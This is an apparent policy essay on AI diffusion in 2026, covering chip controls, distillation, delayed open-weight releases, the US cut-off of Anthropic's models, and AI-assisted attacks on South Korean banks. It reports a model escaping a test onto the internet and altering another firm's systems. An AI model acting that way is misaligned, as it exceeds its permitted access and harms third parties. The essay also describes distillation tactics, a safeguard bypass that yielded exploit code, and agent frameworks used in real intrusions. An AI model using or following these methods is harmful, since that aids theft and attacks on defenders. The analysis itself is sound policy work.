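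Past chip controls give reason to doubt that restrictions will stop Chinese developers. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how American officials underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a processor much more advanced than the controls were supposed to let China's chip makers produce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, but he thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If so, the controls are gaining the United States time now but reducing its ability to slow China later.

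### The dispute over distillation

American developers made their accusations public in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, and Google reported similar attempts against Gemini, according to the online journal Just Security. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

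The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these details for four of the seven companies it accused:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | An instruction that made Claude reveal its reasoning |
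| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Among others, secretly sending Kimi customers' requests to Claude |
| DeepSeek | Over 12 million | 14 days in July | Secretly sending its own users' requests to Claude |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July | Among others, rotating 273 accounts to collect Claude's reasoning |

Claude's reasoning is valuable because a model can learn more from seeing how another model solved a problem than from seeing only the answer.

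The FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a similar warning that month. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), they named six Chinese companies, including all four in the table, and said the copying had gone on since 2024.

Moonshot had already denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That could be true even if Anthropic is right about the accounts, because a better architecture and copied training examples can both improve a model. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped.

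Developers respond by closing suspicious accounts, hiding their models' reasoning and blocking requests that look like attempts to extract it. Alibaba's campaign was fairly easy to recognize because its 3,500 or so accounts all used the same instruction. But even at the campaign's peak, each account averaged only about 850 requests a day, and a busy company might send as many. A copier who varied the instructions would therefore be harder to find.

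Better defences seem to have some effect. Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable, found it too well protected, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Moonshot has also had trouble getting data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to one of Reuters' sources, but has begun distilling Google's and Meta's instead. Copiers can also switch models quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that when the company released a new model during an earlier distillation campaign, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours. One company's defences therefore do little unless others with comparable models have similar defences.

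Blocking distillation also doesn't stop developers from improving a model in other ways, such as training it on simulated tasks, which led to GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability. And once a strong open-weight model exists, anyone can train on its outputs without an account that a provider could close.

Kyle Chan thinks defences against distillation will affect some Chinese developers sooner than chip controls will, because copied outputs are most useful in *post-training*, the stage that refines a base model for particular tasks. Developers can repeat post-training every few months to produce an update. Chip controls have a larger effect on *pretraining*, the long and expensive first stage that produces the base model for a new flagship. But the distillation defences reportedly delayed a flagship, GLM-5.5, so the two stages aren't entirely separate.

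These defences create problems for honest customers. A programmer who cannot see a model's reasoning will find it harder to work out why the model made a mistake, and stricter identity checks may exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A broad legal ban on distillation would also hurt American open models. LawAI, which studies AI law, quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making such models.

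### Testing before release

Developers can also choose to slow diffusion by waiting to publish a model's weights. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI took 264 days to release the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it in 2019. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all came out the day they were announced. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model.

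*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks in August 2026 while vetted security partners tested it. OpenAI and Anthropic still limit their best hacking models to registered organizations and have no date for ending that restriction. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page when he warned that open models with such hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

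A two-week delay gives a developer enough time to discover that a model is unusually dangerous and cancel the release. But Z.ai published the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while still withholding the main model, and Anthropic's researchers later used Flash to build the $20.40 exploit. A safety delay should therefore cover every version with the capability that caused concern.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer gives more people access as evidence of safety accumulates, and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. They point out that developers currently have no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

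Z.ai has since helped to write one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it produced in November with the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, applies only to open models near the frontier. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that call for stronger precautions. To judge how close a model is to them, a developer considers four things:

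- where and how people will use the model;
- who might misuse it;
- what dangerous abilities it has;
- how well society could withstand the harm.

Tse and colleagues want open models to have a lower warning level than closed ones, because developers can't add protections to an open model after release. An ability to find software flaws that would be tolerable in a model behind account checks might be too dangerous in one that can be downloaded.

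It matters that a leading open developer accepts this principle. But the framework is voluntary, and it is in tension with Z.ai's commercial interest in publishing quickly. Its list of open-weight risks also omits people losing control of AI, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

The US government's voluntary safety review of new models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026) objects to this in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, citing two Meta models. During a security test, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the newer model from testing.

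Such tests can still be useful even though users can remove an open model's safeguards, because testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can then do, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer to the common objection that the tests are pointless than MacCarthy's, which is that people can get around closed models' safeguards too.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail the tests. American law can reach Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies, so a ban would hinder many casual attackers, who have to rent servers. Critics say that bad actors would download the models abroad, and a ban would do little against a foreign army or a gang with access to a host elsewhere. MacCarthy therefore hopes for an agreement with China, and suggests making access to the US market depend on passing the tests.

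### Who a delay affects

Withholding a model is useful only if it delays the right people. Commey's paper analyzes this using three groups. *Sophisticated attackers*, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal a model's weights, distil the model or buy access through a middleman. *Opportunistic attackers* use whatever is easy to get. *Defenders* include hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

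If a developer withholds a model, members of each group look for an adequate substitute. They find one at a rate of *λ* per year, so the average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the chance of still having none after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Releasing the model gives it to everyone immediately. At time *t*, the release has therefore added

*q* × *e*^(−*λt*)

to a group's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group.

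If a model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, releasing it adds more to the capability of whichever group is slower to find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2 a year. After one year, the release has added 3.7 times as much to attackers' capability as to defenders', so withholding the model mainly holds back attackers. If the rates are reversed, withholding it mainly holds back defenders.

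A rival's release changes this comparison. Suppose one developer withholds a model and a competitor publishes an equivalent one four months later. Sophisticated attackers find other substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and hospitals at 0.3, while opportunistic attackers find none. If the rival publishes after *R* years, the average delay is (1 − *e*^(−*λR*))/*λ*, which gives these results:

| Group | Average delay if no rival publishes | Average delay if a rival publishes after four months |
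|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 8 months | 3.1 months |
| Hospitals | 40 months | 3.8 months |
| Opportunistic attackers | No limit | 4 months |

The rival cuts the extra time that hospitals wait, compared with sophisticated attackers, from 32 months to less than one. With the rival, the first developer's decision does little harm to hospitals but also gives them little time to prepare.

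That time is more useful if some defenders get the model early, which Commey calls a "defender-first window". It gives them a real head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With defenders completing this work at a rate of *μ* per year and a window of *τ* years, the chance of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

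where *λ* is the rate for sophisticated attackers. Suppose that rate is again 1.5, and defenders need about five months on average (*μ* = 2.5, Commey's illustrative figure). A window of two weeks, like Z.ai's, has a 9% chance of success. Four months gives 46% and a year gives 61%. Even an unlimited window gives only 63%, because some attackers find a substitute first. Making defenders faster can therefore be worth more than making the window longer.

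Whether a developer should publish a model's weights remains an open question. Commey compares four policies: keeping a model closed, opening it to defenders first, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with few restrictions. Commey weighs the benefits of wider access against the damage from opportunistic attackers and the losses that arise because nobody can recall published weights. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 44%, opening to defenders first in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and publishing with few restrictions in 7%.

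Those percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. The share for keeping the model closed rises from 8% with the narrowest range to 32% with the widest. Commey also assumes in the basic model that defenders can use published weights immediately. A hospital without a suitable server or trained staff may take months to start using them, while a criminal gang starts the same day. When Commey allows for such delays, immediate release beats the defender-first window only if defenders can start using the model before sophisticated attackers do.

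Withholding a model is most likely to stop attackers who have no alternative, such as the angry, untrained person in Amodei's example of a biological attack. It works best when no competitor is close to an equivalent model. It is least useful against a foreign intelligence agency that already has an equivalent model, and in that case it can leave hospitals and small software projects worse off. Nobody has measured how quickly any of these groups find substitutes, so a developer who claims that withholding a model gives defenders more time is largely guessing.

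Some defenders could get help without a public release. For emergencies like the break-in at Hugging Face, Commey suggests giving hospitals and power companies a vetted model to run on their own machines, or adding a special mode to a closed service so that it accepts requests from identified responders. Commey would also tie a later public release to milestones, such as tested patches, instead of a fixed date. A developer can keep to that plan only until a rival releases an equivalent model.

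## Whether cutting off access works as pressure

A cut-off can force another party to change its behavior if that party feels the loss and knows how to regain access. In June 2026, a US government order cut off users around the world, including those in allied countries, from two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. It was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*.

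Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer limits on hacking, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a program that lets trusted organizations use Anthropic's models to find software flaws. Anthropic released both on June 9, three days before the order.

### The order and its legal basis

The Commerce Department's letter, which Anthropic received on June 12, barred every foreign national from both models, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

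The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter's legal grounds were a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a rule meant to keep exports away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

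It is also unclear whether letting foreigners use a model counts as exporting it. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology itself is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users send and receive text without seeing the model's weights. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers, but the article considers this argument weak because the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

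The procedure was very fast. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. That makes a cut-off easy to threaten, although a court could still decide that the bureau lacks the power to impose one.

### The stated reason and the settlement

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order did not stop attackers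 from getting this particular help, because they could download a model that provided it.

The order has other explanations. Financial News' *Did the U.S. government's export restrictions on Anthropic's model* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials considered controls after finding that Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model more widely than approved. Some observers saw it as punishment for the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks.

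On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department lifted the controls on June 30, and general access began returning the next day.

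In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also stopped more harmless programming requests. It made four commitments to the government:

- early access to important new models, so that officials can test them and their safeguards before release;
- quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards;
- staff and compute for joint research;
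- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic describes these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded because of the order. But the order did get Fable withdrawn. Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily, according to a report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

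The cut-off may have influenced other developers too. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the voluntary review process. The best evidence that the cut-off worked as pressure therefore concerns American developers, who lose sales when the government stops them from serving customers.

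### Who lost access

Most users lost less than the headlines suggested, because they had had Fable 5 for only three days and could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8. For many customers, the next best option was therefore an older Anthropic model. Tunguz, an investor, cites spending data in which Fable 5 made up only 6% of customers' Anthropic tokens a month after its launch. The outage took up much of that month, so this figure may understate demand, but most customers' work ran on other models.

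Many Mythos 5 users had barely started using the model when the order came. Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency had joined Glasswing about ten days earlier and had received their login details, but weren't yet actively using the model, according to *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership* (Shin, 2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency had been invited to join but then learned that it could no longer have access, Techzine reported. Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost Mythos 5 because of the order, according to a report cited by GovConWire.

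This makes June a poor guide to what would happen if a government cut off every American model, or one that hospitals had relied on for years. A cut-off aimed at a single country might also be easier to carry out, because nothing has to be switched off elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve China, including Hong Kong. Some users would get around such a block with false accounts, but it would do much less damage to American companies and agencies than a broader one, which would make the threat more credible.

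### What foreign governments did

European politicians reacted with the most alarm. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) said a foreign "kill switch" was "no longer a hypothesis". According to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026), a British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Many politicians called for faster development of European models, especially those of the French company Mistral. The order may have strengthened support for the European Commission's plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, but it can't have caused the plan. The Commission published it on June 3, before Anthropic released Fable 5.

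Japan provides better evidence of substitution. On June 16, the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the suspension was "not necessarily a major issue" because Japan was still setting up its tests of Mythos. *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (Japan's Financial Services Agency, 2026) records her proposal to speed up tests with another supplier. Eight days later, Google offered Japan's three largest banks CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs software flaws. OpenAI's tool was already available, and the US Treasury secretary had told Katayama that Mythos would soon return, according to the agency.

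All three suppliers are American, so Japan's alternatives protect it from trouble at one developer but not from a US restriction that covers all of them. Katayama mentioned Chinese open models only as a possible source of misuse. The order also can't fully explain the new tool, since Google already planned to release CodeMender worldwide at the end of July.

India looked for substitutes for Mythos while still seeking access to it by trying to join Glasswing. S. Krishnan, the head of India's IT ministry, said officials were testing critical software with other models that were "60-70% as capable" as Mythos (Gupta, 2026, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*). He didn't name the models, so it is unclear whether India could still use them if the US cut off access more widely.

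Gupta also reported in early July that Mythos 5 remained limited to Glasswing's original participants, although Anthropic had announced the end of the export controls on both models. Anthropic was still consulting the US government about restoring access for foreign partners, so informal control over Mythos 5 seems to have continued after the export controls ended.

South Korea's science minister said on June 18 that the country's own technological capabilities were "more important than ever", Bloomingbit reported. That same day, Anthropic added details of a memorandum of understanding with the South Korean government to its announcement of a new Seoul office. The two sides presumably negotiated the memorandum before the order, but the government didn't abandon it. South Korea had also started its program to develop national models before June.

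### What users switched to

Figures from OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, give some idea of how customers responded. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, collected the following shares of the tokens that users sent to models. The last column multiplies Anthropic's share by the total:

| Week in June 2026 | Total tokens | GLM models' share | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens |
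|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 0% | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 released and withdrawn) | 29 trillion | 0% | 20.7% | 6.0 trillion |
| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 reaches OpenRouter) | 32 trillion | 4.7% | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 6.7% | 17.6% | 5.6 trillion |

According to the post, GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The timing is consistent with this, but GLM-5.2 was also new, cheap and good at programming, so it would probably have attracted customers anyway. The zeros in the post are also doubtful, because its own daily figures imply that an older GLM model had almost 2% of traffic in the first week. That would make GLM's real gain closer to five percentage points than seven.

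The measured change also depends on the starting week. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5% from the week of Fable 5's release to the end of June, but it rose by over a fifth if measured from the week before the release, though the whole market grew by a third. Customers did not leave Anthropic in large numbers, at least on OpenRouter.

Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter before the order, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Some developers told The Information that they felt "burned" after building products on Fable 5. According to the same article, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was trying GLM-5.2 and Kimi, but its chief executive gave cost as the reason. One analyst expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some work to GLM-5.2 and keep their other suppliers.

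Even a small shift to other models can last. An Indian bank that changes models has to test the new one, retrain staff and perhaps obtain regulatory approval, and it would have to repeat much of this to go back. Companies can also prepare for the next cut-off in ways that token counts would not show, such as making sure their software works with two models.

### A cut-off without a demand

The order was a security measure, and the United States didn't ask any foreign government for anything in return for access, so Japan had no demand to give in to. Four days after the order, Katayama was still waiting for an official explanation. The case shows that Washington can cut off its allies within hours, but not that doing so can make them change their policies.

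Allies started asking for special treatment. Katayama wanted Japan to receive information on a "most-favored basis". A partner at an Indian law firm told Gupta that India should seek the status of an ally instead of accepting access at Washington's discretion. If Lutnick can change the list of approved users whenever he likes, every government that hopes to join it has a reason to stay on good terms with the United States. This is Hirschman's influence effect, which can work without an open threat.

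However, the United States also had to reassure its partners. In late June, while Fable 5 was still off, Krishnan said American officials had told India that access to technology, once provided, "will not be cut off", according to South Asian Herald (2026). The promise may not be binding, but breaking it would make later promises less believable. To pressure India by threatening its access, the United States would have to overcome either the promise or India's growing doubts about American suppliers.

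A threat to withhold one model also weakens over time. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), assumed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind Fable and open models less than a year. By September, the open GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos 5's predecessor. To maintain pressure for several years, the United States would have to withhold each new generation of every developer's models. Foreign customers would then have both the time and a strong reason to find other suppliers.

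### The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

The Pentagon used a different kind of cut-off against Anthropic by withholding its business. It wanted AI suppliers to let their models be used "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

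The designation barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their government work, whereas an ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms just buys elsewhere. Unlike the June order, the designation followed a clear disagreement, and Anthropic knew which terms the Pentagon wanted it to accept.

The courts have reached different conclusions because the government relied on two laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic requested a rehearing on October 13, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

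So far, Anthropic has fought the designation in court instead of accepting the Pentagon's terms. The commitments it made in June don't mention autonomous weapons or surveillance. The pressure has lost the company government business but has not visibly changed its policy. It may have had more effect on other developers, who can see what happens to a supplier that refuses, but it is hard to know which conditions they have decided not to ask for.

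### Substitutes and ethical conditions

The same substitutes that protect customers from exploitation also help them escape a developer's ethical conditions. In the earlier example, a customer with an open-weight alternative lost 25 in the first year by leaving a closed service. That customer would accept a condition if complying meant losing 10 but leave if it meant losing 40, whether the condition was a higher price or a ban on surveillance.

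But the two kinds of condition affect different customers. A large price rise would make hospitals, banks and armies all consider leaving. A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't affect hospitals, so they would stay. The customers most likely to leave would be those who want to build the weapons, and they are the only ones the ban was meant to stop. Cheap substitutes can therefore undermine an ethical condition even if almost all of a developer's customers accept it.

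The Pentagon probably needs a rival closed model more than an open one, since a military may not want to use a model several months behind an opponent's. But the developer of an open-weight model couldn't later restrict or change a copy on the Pentagon's own computers, whereas a closed rival could do so with its model even if it agreed to every use today. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

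Refusing still delays the customer, who has to test and approve a replacement, and it keeps the developer from helping with something it considers wrong. But a restriction may only send people to an older model, as Fable's defences against distillation did with Z.ai.

Substitutes are more clearly welcome when a developer's conditions are questionable. After researchers objected to Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, Anthropic made the limits visible but kept them (The Next Web, 2026). A university that considers those limits unfair can use an open model for the blocked work, but an army can also use one to avoid a limit on surveillance, because a developer can't publish weights that only the university can use.

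Conditions on how AI is used would be harder to avoid if they applied to the user instead of the supplier. Even if every American developer refused to support mass surveillance, the Pentagon could still download a Chinese model or pay to develop its own. A law that banned the surveillance itself would apply whichever model the Pentagon used.

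## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

Attackers and defenders can download the same model, so wide access makes people less safe only if attackers gain more from it than defenders do. Which side gains more could differ between computer security and biology, because a software company can send users a fix within hours, while a vaccine takes months to make and longer to deliver.

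### What decides the balance

AI has cut the cost of finding software flaws much more than the cost of fixing them, and only defenders have to pay for fixes. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, each of which costs $10,000 to find and $5,000 to fix. Its maker must spend $1.5 million to remove them all, while an attacker needs only one flaw, which costs $10,000 to find. If AI cuts the cost of finding a flaw to $500, the maker's total cost falls by 63%, to $550,000, and the attacker's falls by 95%. But once the maker has fixed all the flaws, the attacker has none left to find. AI can therefore help attackers more at first, even if it eventually helps defenders more.

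The time a repair takes matters for a similar reason. Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at a rate *a* of 0.1 a year, or once in ten years on average, and defenders find it at a rate *d* of 0.3. Defenders then need *T* years to write a fix and get users to install it. The chance that they find the flaw first and finish the repair before attackers find it is

*d*/(*a* + *d*) × *e*^(−*aT*).

If AI speeds up both sides equally, the first part of the formula stays at 75%, but the second part shrinks:

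| Speed of finding flaws, both sides | Chance of repair in time if it takes 90 days | If it takes two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 73% | 75% |
| 10 times faster | 59% | 72% |
| 100 times faster | 6% | 51% |

Defenders fall behind even though AI helps them search for flaws as much as it helps attackers. To keep up, they also have to repair flaws faster. The 90 days in the table are realistic because researchers conventionally wait that long before publishing a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

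Defenders do best when one repair protects many users. When a web browser's developers fix a flaw, the update protects everyone who installs it. But a bank that has left an old server exposed has to fix the problem itself, and doing so doesn't protect other banks.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. They compare AI to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as some people had feared, but software developers now routinely use them to secure important open-source software. The researchers expect developers to use AI in the same way to remove flaws before they release new code. Attackers would then gain nothing from the time it takes to repair those flaws, because no user would have the flawed version.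 In the short term, the researchers think attackers could have the advantage if AI developers release their models carelessly.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic acted on this reasoning in April 2026, when it offered Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing instead of selling it to everyone. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and about 50 organizations were taking part by late May.

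The model made it very cheap to search for security flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old. The model also reduced the skill needed. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. An untrained attacker could presumably have done the same.

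By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Progress was slower with open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Each fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Businesses using the less capable Opus 4.7 had fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code. For these repairs, controlling the code seems to have mattered more than having the best model.

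The backlog has since grown. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in November. Anthropic's figure for the same date was 629. The ledger lists only about a fifth of the findings, which may explain the difference, but both numbers are small compared with the almost 38,000 suspected flaws. Between September 8 and November 2, the number of suspected flaws grew by nearly 12,000, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

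More than 1,600 entries in the ledger were duplicates. Patrick Garrity, who did the count for VulnCheck, had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw. If that happened here, the count of fixes somewhat understates how safe software is. It would also mean that other people, some of them attackers, can find these flaws.

False alarms take time that maintainers could spend fixing real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 by early November. He rejected 19 and rated six as minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic now also sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them.

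In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier disputes the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that outsiders can't check Anthropic's data. Garrity adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws he attributes to Anthropic. This low number could mean that the flaws weren't very useful to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time. It is weak evidence about what attackers would have done with the model itself, since they would have chosen their own targets.

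By August, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, so the restricted release gave selected defenders a head start of about four months. Mozilla and other large partners used that time to repair their own products. Volunteers benefited much less because they had more reports than they could handle. The ledger still listed only 202 fixes in early September.

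### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

The first of a series of break-ins at South Korean financial firms came to light on September 30, 2026. Within a week, intruders had exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. The data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. Shinhan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank accounted for nearly all of those affected.

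By November 5, regulators had counted 40 incidents at 37 firms, with over 470,000 records leaked and about $745,000 stolen, according to The Korea Times's *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). These later figures probably cover more than one attacker. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange* mentions internet addresses from North Korea, for example, though attackers can disguise their location.

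Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese security engineer wrote to automate *penetration testing*, in which a tester attacks a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX supplies an AI model with tools and a plan. According to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, it can connect to ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

The American security company CrowdStrike examined files the attacker had left exposed online. It found that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, along with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). DeepSeek ran inside ARTEX, while the other two ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can work with other companies' models. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who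 wanted money, but it hasn't identified anyone with certainty.

The case does not prove that open weights are dangerous. DeepSeek and Z.ai let anyone download their models, but The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller or other middleman. The attacker may never have downloaded a model, and a cheap closed service with lax controls might have worked just as well. Grok 4.6 is a closed model. Nobody has shown how much each model contributed, or whether the attacker could have managed with closed models alone.

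A less publicized campaign is somewhat better evidence. In August and September, Chinese-speaking attackers used a similar program, Cairn, against at least 19 organizations, including semiconductor companies, defence bodies and human rights groups. They broke into or took data from ten of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). All 25 operations ran on GLM-5.2 or one of two DeepSeek models, and none of the models refused. Even here, it isn't clear whether the attackers ran the models on their own machines.

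Security researchers at Palo Alto Networks think one person or a small team carried out the whole campaign. They concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication, because the attackers relied on old, familiar weaknesses. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) similarly reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI.

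Low prices matter more to an attacker with hundreds of targets than to an attacker with one. In October, another group used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in under two weeks, and CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got well inside nine. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Based on the costs AISI reported for its simulated network attack, that many tokens would cost about $1,200 with the Claude models AISI tested and $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Two hundred intrusions of that size would cost about $240,000 with the Claude models and $3,300 with DeepSeek.

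People still direct these campaigns. Google's researchers told iTnews that they had seen no evidence of hacking that runs entirely without a human. ARTEX's author withdrew the program in October because of its misuse, but copies still circulate, as they would if a developer withdrew a model's weights.

The South Korean firms had weaknesses that no AI model could have fixed. *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that KB Kookmin Bank had 17 dedicated security specialists among 1,673 technology staff and expected to spend only 60% of its security budget for the year. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reported that regulators had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by October 8.

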